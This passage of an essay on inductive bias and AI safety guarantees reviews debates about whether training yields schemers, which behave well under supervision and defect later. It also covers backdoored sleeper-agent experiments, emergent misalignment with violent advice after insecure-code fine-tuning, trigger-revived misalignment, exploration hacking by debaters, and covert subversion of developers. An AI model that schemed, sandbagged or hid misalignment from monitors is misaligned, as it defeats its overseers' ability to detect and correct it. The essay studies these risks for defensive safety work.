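Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on a bias toward speed. Larger models do better partly because they can spend more computation on a simpler algorithm. He cites an experiment on translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest model that fitted the training data perfectly had about the worst loss on new data. He infers that limiting models' computation makes them generalize badly, so competition will push developers away from doing it. Carlsmith gives speed more weight, and thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more than the simplicity of a schemer's goal.

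Overall, Hubinger guesses that gradient descent favours deceptive models in both cases, but he doesn't know how strongly. He describes the shortfall as some number of "bits underwater". At 10 bits, the odds against an aligned model are about a thousand to one, and he thinks a modest change to training might reverse them. At 10,000 bits, the odds are about 10³⁰¹⁰ to one, and developers might have to redesign training altogether. His analysis doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

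### Whether networks have a place for a goal

The simplicity argument assumes that a model's goal is a separate component that can be short or long. Hubinger says he doesn't necessarily expect real models to look like this. Belrose and Pope think this assumption is a bad guide to them, because a planner that works equally well for any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. They expect training to produce more specialized machinery.

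Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal is only a way of summarizing behaviour, and that even an explicit objective inside a system needn't determine what the system does. Their example is a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. If it scores enough plans, it will find some that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. They don't expect it to find a plan for blackmailing the administrators, because the scoring model was trained on ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give such a plan an extreme score.

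That is plausible for this planner, but people do act on explicit goals. Carlsmith's example is someone who buys a flight to New York because they want to go there. An AI that plans this way would have a goal in a sense strong enough for scheming, whatever its goal consists of physically.

Belrose and Pope object that the word "simplicity" is ambiguous. If a simple model is one with a short description in a language that gives likely models short descriptions, then calling schemers simple only asserts that they are likely. Belrose and Pope prefer to look at the known biases of neural networks, and they think two of these count against scheming.

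The first argument is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to carry out. This argument is weaker now that language models commonly write out long reasoning before they answer, since each step can build on the text of earlier ones. The second is that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer under supervision. This second argument is better, although Carlsmith would describe the schemer as pursuing the same goal throughout. Whether the change counts as complicated depends on whether the bias applies to outputs or to the algorithm that produces them.

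Hubinger has since cited experiments in which he and his colleagues deliberately trained language models to reason deceptively. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He regards this as strong evidence that training alone won't remove such reasoning. Critics replied that a planted behaviour may be much harder to remove than one that arises as a means to some goal. The experiments also don't test whether ordinary training would create a schemer.

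### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The argument over Belrose and Pope's essay resumed after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. By then, defenders of the pessimistic view were telling a wider public that an AI may not pursue the goal it was trained for, because there are many ways to perform well in training.

One reviewer of the essay objected that this argument counts possibilities without weighing them. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The reviewer also noted that the video game agent learned to seek the game's coin when researchers moved it in just a couple of percent of the training levels, even though a vast number of strange rules would have fitted those levels too. If the existence of such rules were a good reason to expect failure, we should also expect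 image classifiers and chatbots to fail, and they mostly work.

Another commenter replied that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. The specification "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and nearly all its completions are bad. Moving the coin corrects a simple agent because it loses reward when it pursues the wrong goal. A capable schemer gets full reward with any goal, so no training level would correct it. The commenter conceded that the count provides negligible evidence if other considerations rule out scheming.

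The coin experiment shows that a little varied data can remove a wrong rule that changes behaviour in training, but it can't show that data would remove a wrong goal that leaves that behaviour unchanged.

In May 2026, a forum post used Bertrand's paradox to argue that claims about "most possible goals" depend on an arbitrary way of describing minds. A commenter answered that under almost any description, friendly minds are rare unless someone adds a lot of specific information. The author replied with a comparison to evolution. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet evolution reliably produces legged animals because selection can make a rare property common. Nobody in the exchange could show that training selects for friendliness in the same way. The author also accepted that counts provide some evidence, but less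 the further they are from how training works.

### From a probability to a guarantee

A procedure guarantee needs a limit, δ, on the share of training runs that return an unsafe model. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but this is a degree of belief. It could mean that they are sure about one run in a thousand produces a schemer, or that they are 99.9% sure no run does and allow a 0.1% chance that every run does.

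A 0.1% risk of scheming in one system can imply different risks across a thousand systems from separate runs. If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a schemer, there is a 63% chance of at least one schemer and probably no more than a few. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that training always produces schemers, there is a 0.1% chance that all thousand systems are schemers. A guarantee with δ at one in a thousand holds in the first case, but fails completely in the second if training does always produce schemers. Belrose and Pope base their number on rejecting the arguments for scheming, which doesn't establish that the risk is low.

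Hubinger can't give a value for δ either, because he can't estimate the number of bits. If his analysis is right, though, more training can't be relied on to remove a schemer. Training on good behaviour can't distinguish between models that already behave perfectly, and he expects that punishing a schemer whenever it is caught would mostly teach it to be more careful.

In the experiment with coloured shapes, swapping the colours reveals which rule the classifier learned. The corresponding test for a schemer is a staged opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects such tests to expose some early deceptive models, but to stop working once models can tell a staged opportunity from a real one.

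## How language models fill in what their training data leave open

The colour-swap test may not work on a schemer, but researchers can already run it on ordinary language models. They fine-tune a model on data that fit more than one rule, then test it on questions where the rules give different answers. The model's responses show which rule the training procedure tends to produce, and a procedure guarantee for a language model would have to depend on tendencies of this kind.

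### A hundred copies of one model

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports an experiment that fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final component that outputs the answer. On new examples from the same source, every copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right, and any two copies gave the same answer to about 93% of the questions.

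The team then tested the copies on sentence pairs that a simple rule gets wrong. The rule is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with the nouns swapped, the worst copy got every question wrong and the best got 66.2% right.

All 100 copies would count as low-loss models by any reasonable standard, but a developer who tested one on swapped sentences would learn little about the others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that copies that had learned some grammar lie in separate basins of the loss landscape from copies that relied on shared words. Further small training steps would presumably not move a copy from one basin to the other.

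However, the copies varied mainly on one of the test's six main categories of sentence and performed consistently on the other five. So the same 100 runs could support a guarantee about some unfamiliar inputs and refute a guarantee about others.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The defects in these models vary from run to run. They contrast this with a more familiar kind of failure, in which a classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helps to predict the label in such images, so repeated runs should all learn to use it. To detect underspecification, they retrained models after changing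 only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. They then gave the models stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't cover. They found underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

Larger models can be less predictable than smaller ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a small dataset for each of two sizes of BERT. A model's test score depends partly on which questions the test happens to include, so the paper estimates how much the true error rate varies between runs. The standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. These figures are for inputs similar to the training data, where one would expect runs to differ least.

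### A reliable preference for the wrong rule

The game agent that learned to go right instead of seeking the coin has the opposite problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the original experiment, in which researchers moved the coin from its usual place and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this, and *CoinRun* (2023) found the same behaviour in an agent trained on 100,000 levels. That agent reached the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any attempt to reach the coin.

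Nobody could say in advance which rule a given BERT copy would learn, but the preference in the coin experiment was stable enough for other teams to reproduce. A developer could therefore have predicted the failure, but only after the first team had found it. The failure was also easy to fix. In the 2022 replication, the agent learned to find the coin anywhere in the level once training placed it at random within the last fifth.

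### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known example in language models came in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with security flaws (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational setting.

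The training data contained only programming tasks, and at least two kinds of model would fit them. One writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged, while the other has become malicious in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found the second outcome highly unexpected.

The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original 20% rate comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

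Harmless training data can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a similar effect from aligned data in four models and three tasks.

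### The narrow solution and the general one

A model trained to write insecure code can learn a narrow solution, in which it writes insecure code but does nothing else wrong, or a general one, in which it is generally malicious. If both have a low loss, comparing them directly measures inductive bias. In a 2026 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues made this comparison and found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by each solution's efficiency and stability.

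Zhang's team also searched for narrow solutions. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, which might push training towards a different solution. The team looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions than the other. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they asked more questions. In most cases, misalignment grew as the loss fell. The team searched with only one model and one dataset, and varied only the learning rate schedule, so their results can't rule out a narrow solution.

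Schreiber and Goldstein found something close to a narrow solution partway through training. They fine-tuned open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saved each model at intervals, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. When asked to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a large model trained on secure code answered that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them. But at step 8, the large model trained on insecure code had shown no significant misalignment, though it had already learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill. In the runs that eventually became misaligned, models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared.

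This suggests that training passes near a narrow solution and then moves on to a general one. A developer can sometimes stop training before it reaches the general one. Outside users can't access intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but reducing its learning rate to 3% of the default kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because a model can have nearly all of a skill and still have some loss left to remove. If the general solution has the lower loss, further training favours it for reasons other than inductive bias. Stopping early failed on a second task, in which the team trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the general questions, and none could be stopped before that happened with 90% of the task learned. This is probably because bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code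 to questions about harming people.

### How far a trait spreads

If a model learns to give unsafe medical advice, how often will it give unsafe advice about home repairs? Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured pairs of rates like these in five models with many different training settings. Let p be the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic and q the rate on another topic. They found that

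Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how much the second rate changes with the first. For medical and home-repair advice, a single line accounted for 97% of the variation across all the models and settings. The main experiment also covered flattery, and a line accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in each of its 14 pairs of topics.

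A line fitted to some models can be used to predict others. When the team fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. There were exceptions, such as one pair of topics for which one model had a slope of 0.16 and the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

Ordinary regularization hardly changed the slope. In the model that the team studied most closely, varying the penalty on large weights changed the slope by at most 0.13 for any pair of topics. A stronger penalty mostly weakened the training, which reduced both rates together. This is evidence against the idea that regularization will select a narrow solution without being designed to.

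Restricting training to certain layers made more difference. The slope from medical to home-repair advice was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If both lines have an intercept α of −0.5 (a made-up value), a model that gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time gives unsafe repair advice 79% of the time with the steeper line and 60% with the shallower one. At a medical rate of 16%, the order reverses, with repair rates of 13% and 19%. Training only the last layers therefore helps only once the model has learned the trait well, as Mukherjee and colleagues also say. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

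The line is the best quantitative prediction in this literature, but it predicts the rate only for topics already measured in other models, and both topics in each pair concern the same trait. It therefore could not have been used to predict that training on insecure code would lead models to talk about violence.

### Differences between runs and between models

A guarantee about a training procedure requires repeated runs, and most of these experiments have very few. Schreiber and Goldstein ran each of 12 open models with two seeds. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three more with only one. The misalignment score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose by a statistically insignificant 0.99 points on a ten-point scale in one run and by 2.06 in the other.

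Finding no effect in either of a model's two runs is only weak evidence that its training recipe is reliable. After two good runs, the calculation behind the rule of three lets us be 95% confident only that a recipe fails less than about 78% of the time. After three good runs, the limit is still 63%.

Evidence also conflicts on whether the effect grows with scale. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment after training on insecure code, and 0.90 after training on medical advice. With insecure code, only models with more than 200 billion parameters were affected in both runs.

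Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how much worse each became on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, as a share of how much worse it could have become. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, and they trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was 0.57 for a model with 14 billion parameters, 0.31 for one with 70 billion and 0.22 for one with 4 billion. The two newest models had the smallest shifts, 0.08 and 0.001. The lowest figure may be low only because the fine-tuning method reached too little of that model's unusual architecture, and the highest may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

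The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because none of Domingues's models is larger than 70 billion parameters, whereas the correlation depends mostly on models above 200 billion. Domingues and colleagues also found essentially no misalignment from insecure code on the eight original questions, which is consistent with the other study's weak results for smaller models. But neither study supports a confident extrapolation to larger models, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

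A single score can also miss changes in behaviour. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on those questions but still shifted discrimination by 0.18. So a developer might conclude that two recipes have the same bias when only one makes models deceptive.

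*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and argues that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implies. In its experiments, a handful of well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this effect came from the length of the responses, a detail that an alignment guarantee could easily leave out. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

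### Changing the prompt to change the lesson

The educational version of the insecure-code data suggests that context affects what a model learns from the same kind of output. Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. Before fine-tuning, developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training prompts, and they remove it when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish capitals too. Next, they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example without changing the answers. When tested without that instruction, the model trained on these examples answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

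The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. The team added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, including insecure code and the unpopular tastes. Each trained model was much less misaligned on general questions but kept the narrow behaviour even without the instruction. This is further evidence that narrow solutions exist, and that a developer can make training more likely to produce them by adding a sentence to the data.

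The instruction has to describe the trait. When a model was trained on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked about as intended, but a nearly identical one that left out the errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that a suitable instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. They tested this by first teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it.

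A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that in a toy setting, how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training predicted how much it would suppress the trait afterwards. When the training signal combined playfulness with brevity, the right instruction kept almost all the playfulness and removed almost all the brevity. If the instruction brought out the trait too strongly, the predicted effect on the trait became negative.

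Inoculation can also be described less favourably, as making ordinary questions off-distribution. Every training prompt contains the instruction, so the training data don't determine how the model should respond to questions without it, and the model mostly keeps its earlier good behaviour on them. But inputs that resemble the training prompts may still elicit what the model learned. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction as mild as "You write insecure code" could make an inoculated model broadly misaligned again, and they couldn't fully explain why.

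*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines this for three common remedies: inoculation, mixing benign examples into the bad data, and training on good behaviour afterwards. All three could appear to work on standard tests, but the treated models were as broadly misaligned as untreated ones when the prompt contained a trigger related to the original training. These triggers were hard to list in advance.

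These models resemble the patched models from the no-free-lunch argument, but their exceptions follow the context of the training data rather than being arbitrary. Nobody intended these exceptions, and an ordinary test wouldn't reveal them.

### What the model learned before

Everything so far concerns fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model with biases of its own. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI is one source of these biases. If most of the training text about AI systems describes them as dangerous, a model might learn to behave that way. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training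 the models to act as assistants weakened both effects but did not remove them.

This is better evidence than most studies of pretraining offer, because the team changed the data and measured the result instead of comparing finished models that differ in many ways. However, the models were small, and pretraining is too expensive for anyone to repeat the experiment often at full scale.

Models with emergent misalignment also retain traces of what they were like before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on each test question before the harmful fine-tuning, and used them to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmlessly it answered the same questions afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were initially better aligned deteriorated more, even after controlling for model size. Those models may simply respond more strongly to any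 fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a model on one task can also broaden what it learns from a later one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that if a model is first fine-tuned on a task with no special instruction, a behaviour it then learns under a particular instruction can spread more readily to other instructions. Developers often fine-tune in several stages, so a bias measured on a model fresh from pretraining may not be the bias of the model they release.

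### Predicting the next surprise

Researchers found most of these biases when a trained model behaved in ways they hadn't expected. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples. Training on outdated names for birds made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset for teaching business skills, which was found after the model's release to have made it more dishonest.

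Only a few dozen cases were known, so Ye and colleagues built a system to find more. It proposes small datasets of about 150 examples, trains a small model on each, and checks the model for one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. It keeps a dataset if the examples look like ordinary training data and language models have trouble guessing the side effect. The search produced 6,575 datasets, and many of them had the same effect on other, larger models.

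Machine-learning researchers then read examples from 64 of the datasets and tried to predict the side effects. They were right 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time. The search was designed to find data that would mislead a reader, so the researchers' score doesn't measure how predictable training is in general. The standard for a side effect was also fairly low. A dataset qualified if it raised the behaviour clearly above its previous rate, which might be close to zero, and at least three answers displayed it. Still, a developer who checks training data by reading it would miss many of these effects.

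One test that takes less compute than fine-tuning is to show the original model some training examples in its prompt and see how it behaves. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) finds that this usually indicates the direction and rough size of fine-tuning's effect, but often understates the size. One check used a dataset in which a model claims to be conscious. The fine-tuned model objected to having its persona changed in 54% of answers, while the original model with ten examples in its prompt objected in 28%. A developer who used the prompt test to set an upper limit on risk would have set it much too low.

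### Whether a guarantee can rely on such biases

An optimist can point out that surprises of this kind tend to become regularities. The coin experiment worked for every team that tried it. Several labs have reproduced emergent misalignment, and a line fitted to four models helps predict a fifth. The theory behind inoculation also passed tests that it could have failed, such as the one with Alice and Bob. Engineers rely on many regularities that nobody has derived from first principles, and the methods for steering these require few resources. On this view, bias is an ordinary empirical property of a training recipe, and developers can use it once they have measured it.

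Pessimists reply that a guarantee has to hold for the next model and for inputs nobody has tried, and that the record on both is poor. Experts didn't expect emergent misalignment, and a leading developer released a model before discovering a side effect of its training data. Remedies that seemed to work left a problem that a trigger could still bring out. Theory hasn't helped much either, since the theorems on gradient descent concern far simpler models. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda on which policies models learn by default when several have a similar loss, avoids the term "inductive bias" for this reason. A commenter on the agenda doubts whether existing research on inductive bias, which mostly concerns low-level properties, has much bearing on something like scheming. The agenda favors building an empirical science of the high-level tendencies directly.

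The pessimist has the better case where a failure would be catastrophic. The experiments on emergent misalignment mostly measure rates of a few percent or more, usually with only a few runs per recipe, so they can't support a δ of one in a thousand or a harm rate of one in a million. The optimist's position is reasonable for a developer who reuses a recipe on a similar model, has measured behavior on the kind of unfamiliar input that matters, and can tolerate and correct some failures.

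Experiments on emergent misalignment detect misalignment only when it shows in the model's answers, as when a model brings up violence in response to a question about how to make money. A schemer would hide its misalignment by giving a helpful answer, so these experiments provide little evidence about how often training would produce a schemer rather than an aligned model.

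## Stating a guarantee with its assumptions and testing them

Most guarantees about unfamiliar inputs depend on some belief about inductive bias, and the evidence for such beliefs is uneven. A developer who relies on such a belief should write it down so that others can challenge it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use a format for this, called a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, for why people can safely use a system in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. An alignment safety case argues more narrowly that a system capable of causing egregious harm on its own initiative won't do so.

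### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch because many details are hypothetical. They consider an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, where the main harm would be sabotage, such as false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre.

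Its training uses debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. In the version Buhl and colleagues prefer, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. They hope this makes honesty the best strategy even on questions too hard for people to judge directly. ("Honest" here simply means correct.)

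The safety case has four main claims:

| Claim | What it mainly rests on | Where generalization comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with different weights | Convergence | Gradient descent must find this equilibrium and not a worse one |
| In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | The training objective | AI models that stand in for human judges must judge new arguments as people would |
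| In deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε | Online training | Behaviour must not change much between updates |
| An error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | The deployment setting | Errors in separate runs must not add up to a plan |

UK AISI calls this kind of argument an asymptotic guarantee: a proof that a process meets a specification if it has enough resources, such as training time and network capacity. It is attractive because nobody has to predict from the training data alone how the model will behave on inputs far from that data. But every claim still depends on an assumption about the learner's inductive bias, as the last column shows.

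The claim about convergence has the largest gap. Developers can see when rewards stop rising, which suggests a local equilibrium. They can't easily detect exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids some strategy so that training won't reinforce it. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule out exploration hacking robustly. They call their belief that it is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

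For the training objective, the safety case compares debate with a hypothetical process, too large to run, that explores every argument and counterargument and consults a judge about each. A debate follows one path through the same tree of arguments and gives evidence about the answer, much as one game of Go gives evidence about which player is stronger. The safety case needs a proof that debate reaches nearly the same answers as the full process, and reasons to think those answers are true. It also needs evidence that small errors in the probabilities would not change the outcome, but it doesn't provide this either. Judges can be checked against known answers in mathematics, but success there may not carry over to questions without known answers.

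Online training then limits the drift. The earlier regret bound, ρk√T, assumed a perfect training objective. If training leaves an error rate of ε′, the bound becomes roughly

ρk√T + ρε′T.

If the worst decision costs $1, the delay is 100 decisions and ε′ is one in a thousand, both terms equal $10 million after 10 billion decisions. Beyond that the second term is larger, so further training of the same kind can't bring the bound below a tenth of a cent per decision.

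To show that these errors are tolerable, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one is the most harmful action available, then ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, one in a thousand is bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in four million. But a model that controls when it errs could behave perfectly in 999 runs and take only bad actions in the next, and its average error rate would be the same. Resetting the datacentre makes such coordination harder, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

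If a single error could be catastrophic, the claims about online training and the deployment setting both fail. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". This result is useful because readers can see which evidence is missing and what would follow from supplying it.

### OpenAI's statement on training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for departing from practice in established industries, where engineers use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. AI researchers have mostly presented theirs as justifications after development.

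*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, asks for the argument earlier, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

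In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlines the practices OpenAI listed, including alignment evaluations, worst-case stress tests, containment, monitoring, approval by senior leaders, and "pre-mortems" in which staff argue against going ahead. He wants OpenAI to carry them out, but doubts that all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

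Buhl and colleagues begin with a theory of why training should produce a correct system, then mark the gaps in it. OpenAI's document begins with measures a developer can take now, and someone still has to argue from those measures to a conclusion about harm. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process. It also acknowledged that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and so relied heavily on security and sandboxing.

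That month OpenAI also agreed to let outside organizations assess parts of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers:

- Nothing in training gave models a reason to do it.
- Demanding tests and deliberate attempts to provoke it don't bring it out.
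- No model has tried it while in use inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned its way towards it, someone could detect that reasoning.

These claims are much better than a general assurance, because an investigator could find any of them false. But a schemer that hadn't yet found a good opportunity to act would also pass the evaluations and leave a clean record of internal use. To conclude that the next deployment will be safe, we must also make an assumption about which kind of model training produces.

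### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company announces that its coding assistant "will not sabotage code". Hardly any observation could contradict this, because the company hasn't specified which version and tasks the claim covers or what counts as sabotage.

The company first has to choose a quantifier, that is, which networks the guarantee covers. Because it retrains the assistant regularly, it limits the claim to the network now in use, version 12. This single-network guarantee lapses at the next update. The inputs are all the changes that the company's engineers request in its own code over the next 90 days, including changes nobody reviews, or 1.8 million changes at 20,000 a day.

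Sabotage is hard to count because it implies intent. The company therefore counts a change as harmful if it disables a test, log or access check without anyone asking for that, and the assistant's summary doesn't mention it. A program can search for most such changes. The definition leaves out subtler harms, such as a plausible mistake in a calculation, which need a separate claim. The company tolerates up to one harmful change in 100,000, or up to 18 on average over the 90 days, because its engineers can restore a missing check before it matters.

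The company tests the assistant on simulated requests, but real ones involve longer tasks and live passwords. Its bias assumption is that at least 95% of runs of its training recipe produce a network whose rate of harm on real requests is at most twice its rate on simulated ones.

By the rule of three, 600,000 simulated requests without a harmful change put the simulated rate below one in 200,000, with 95% confidence. If the assumption holds, the real rate is below one in 100,000. The real rate can still exceed that limit if this run is one of the 5% that break the assumption, or if a harmful network passes the tests by luck, which has at most a 5% chance. So at most 10% of runs would return a network that passes and exceeds the limit. Raising the number of clean tests to 1.4 million cuts the chance of passing by luck to about 0.1%, but the total remains about 5%. More tests of the same kind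 can't lower the total below 5%, because that part comes from the bias assumption.

Finally, the company needs a result that would refute the claim. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the first 300,000 real changes contain three harmful ones on average, and there is only about a 1% chance of eight or more. The company can now write:

> Over the next 90 days, at most one in 100,000 of the changes version 12 makes for our engineers will disable a test, log or access check when no one asked for this and the summary doesn't mention it. We assume that our training recipe rarely produces a network that does this more than twice as often in real use as in our tests. We will withdraw this claim if we find eight or more such changes among the first 300,000.

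This is less reassuring than the original sentence, but an engineer who reads it can decide which code still needs a human reviewer.

### Testing the bias assumption

The most direct test is to repeat the training with different random seeds and compare results on simulated and realistic requests each time. The company would need 59 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs break the assumption. Four violations in 20 runs would be strong evidence that the rate is higher, since four or more would occur less than 2% of the time if the rate were below 5%. Measuring such rare harm takes tens of millions of trials per run, so the company would probably measure something more common, such as unreported changes of any kind, and hope that the rare harm follows the same pattern.

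Repeated runs can reveal the kind of variation found in the hundred copies of BERT, but not a mistake that every run shares. If every run produced an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the right, the results would look consistent. The runs also usually start from the same pretrained model, so they don't show how different pretraining would change the results.

To look for shared mistakes, developers can keep whole kinds of task out of training and use them only for testing. The company might leave out one programming language, all tasks longer than an hour, and all requests that mention a deadline. The number of kinds matters more than the number of requests. Even if someone tested 20 kinds drawn at random from all those that could arise and found no problem, up to 14% of kinds could still be bad, at 95% confidence. (Aligned-PAC makes a similar point about requirements.) In practice,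 developers pick kinds they can think of instead of drawing at random, and once they adjust training in response to a failure, that kind is no longer a fair test.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, measure a bias more directly, by examining how a model extrapolates from very little data. Their inductive-bias probe starts from a proposed "world model", a rule that assigns each input to a state. In the simplest version, it works as follows:

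1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels.

One score is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and the other is how often two inputs in different states get different predictions. Both are needed because a model that always outputs 1 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

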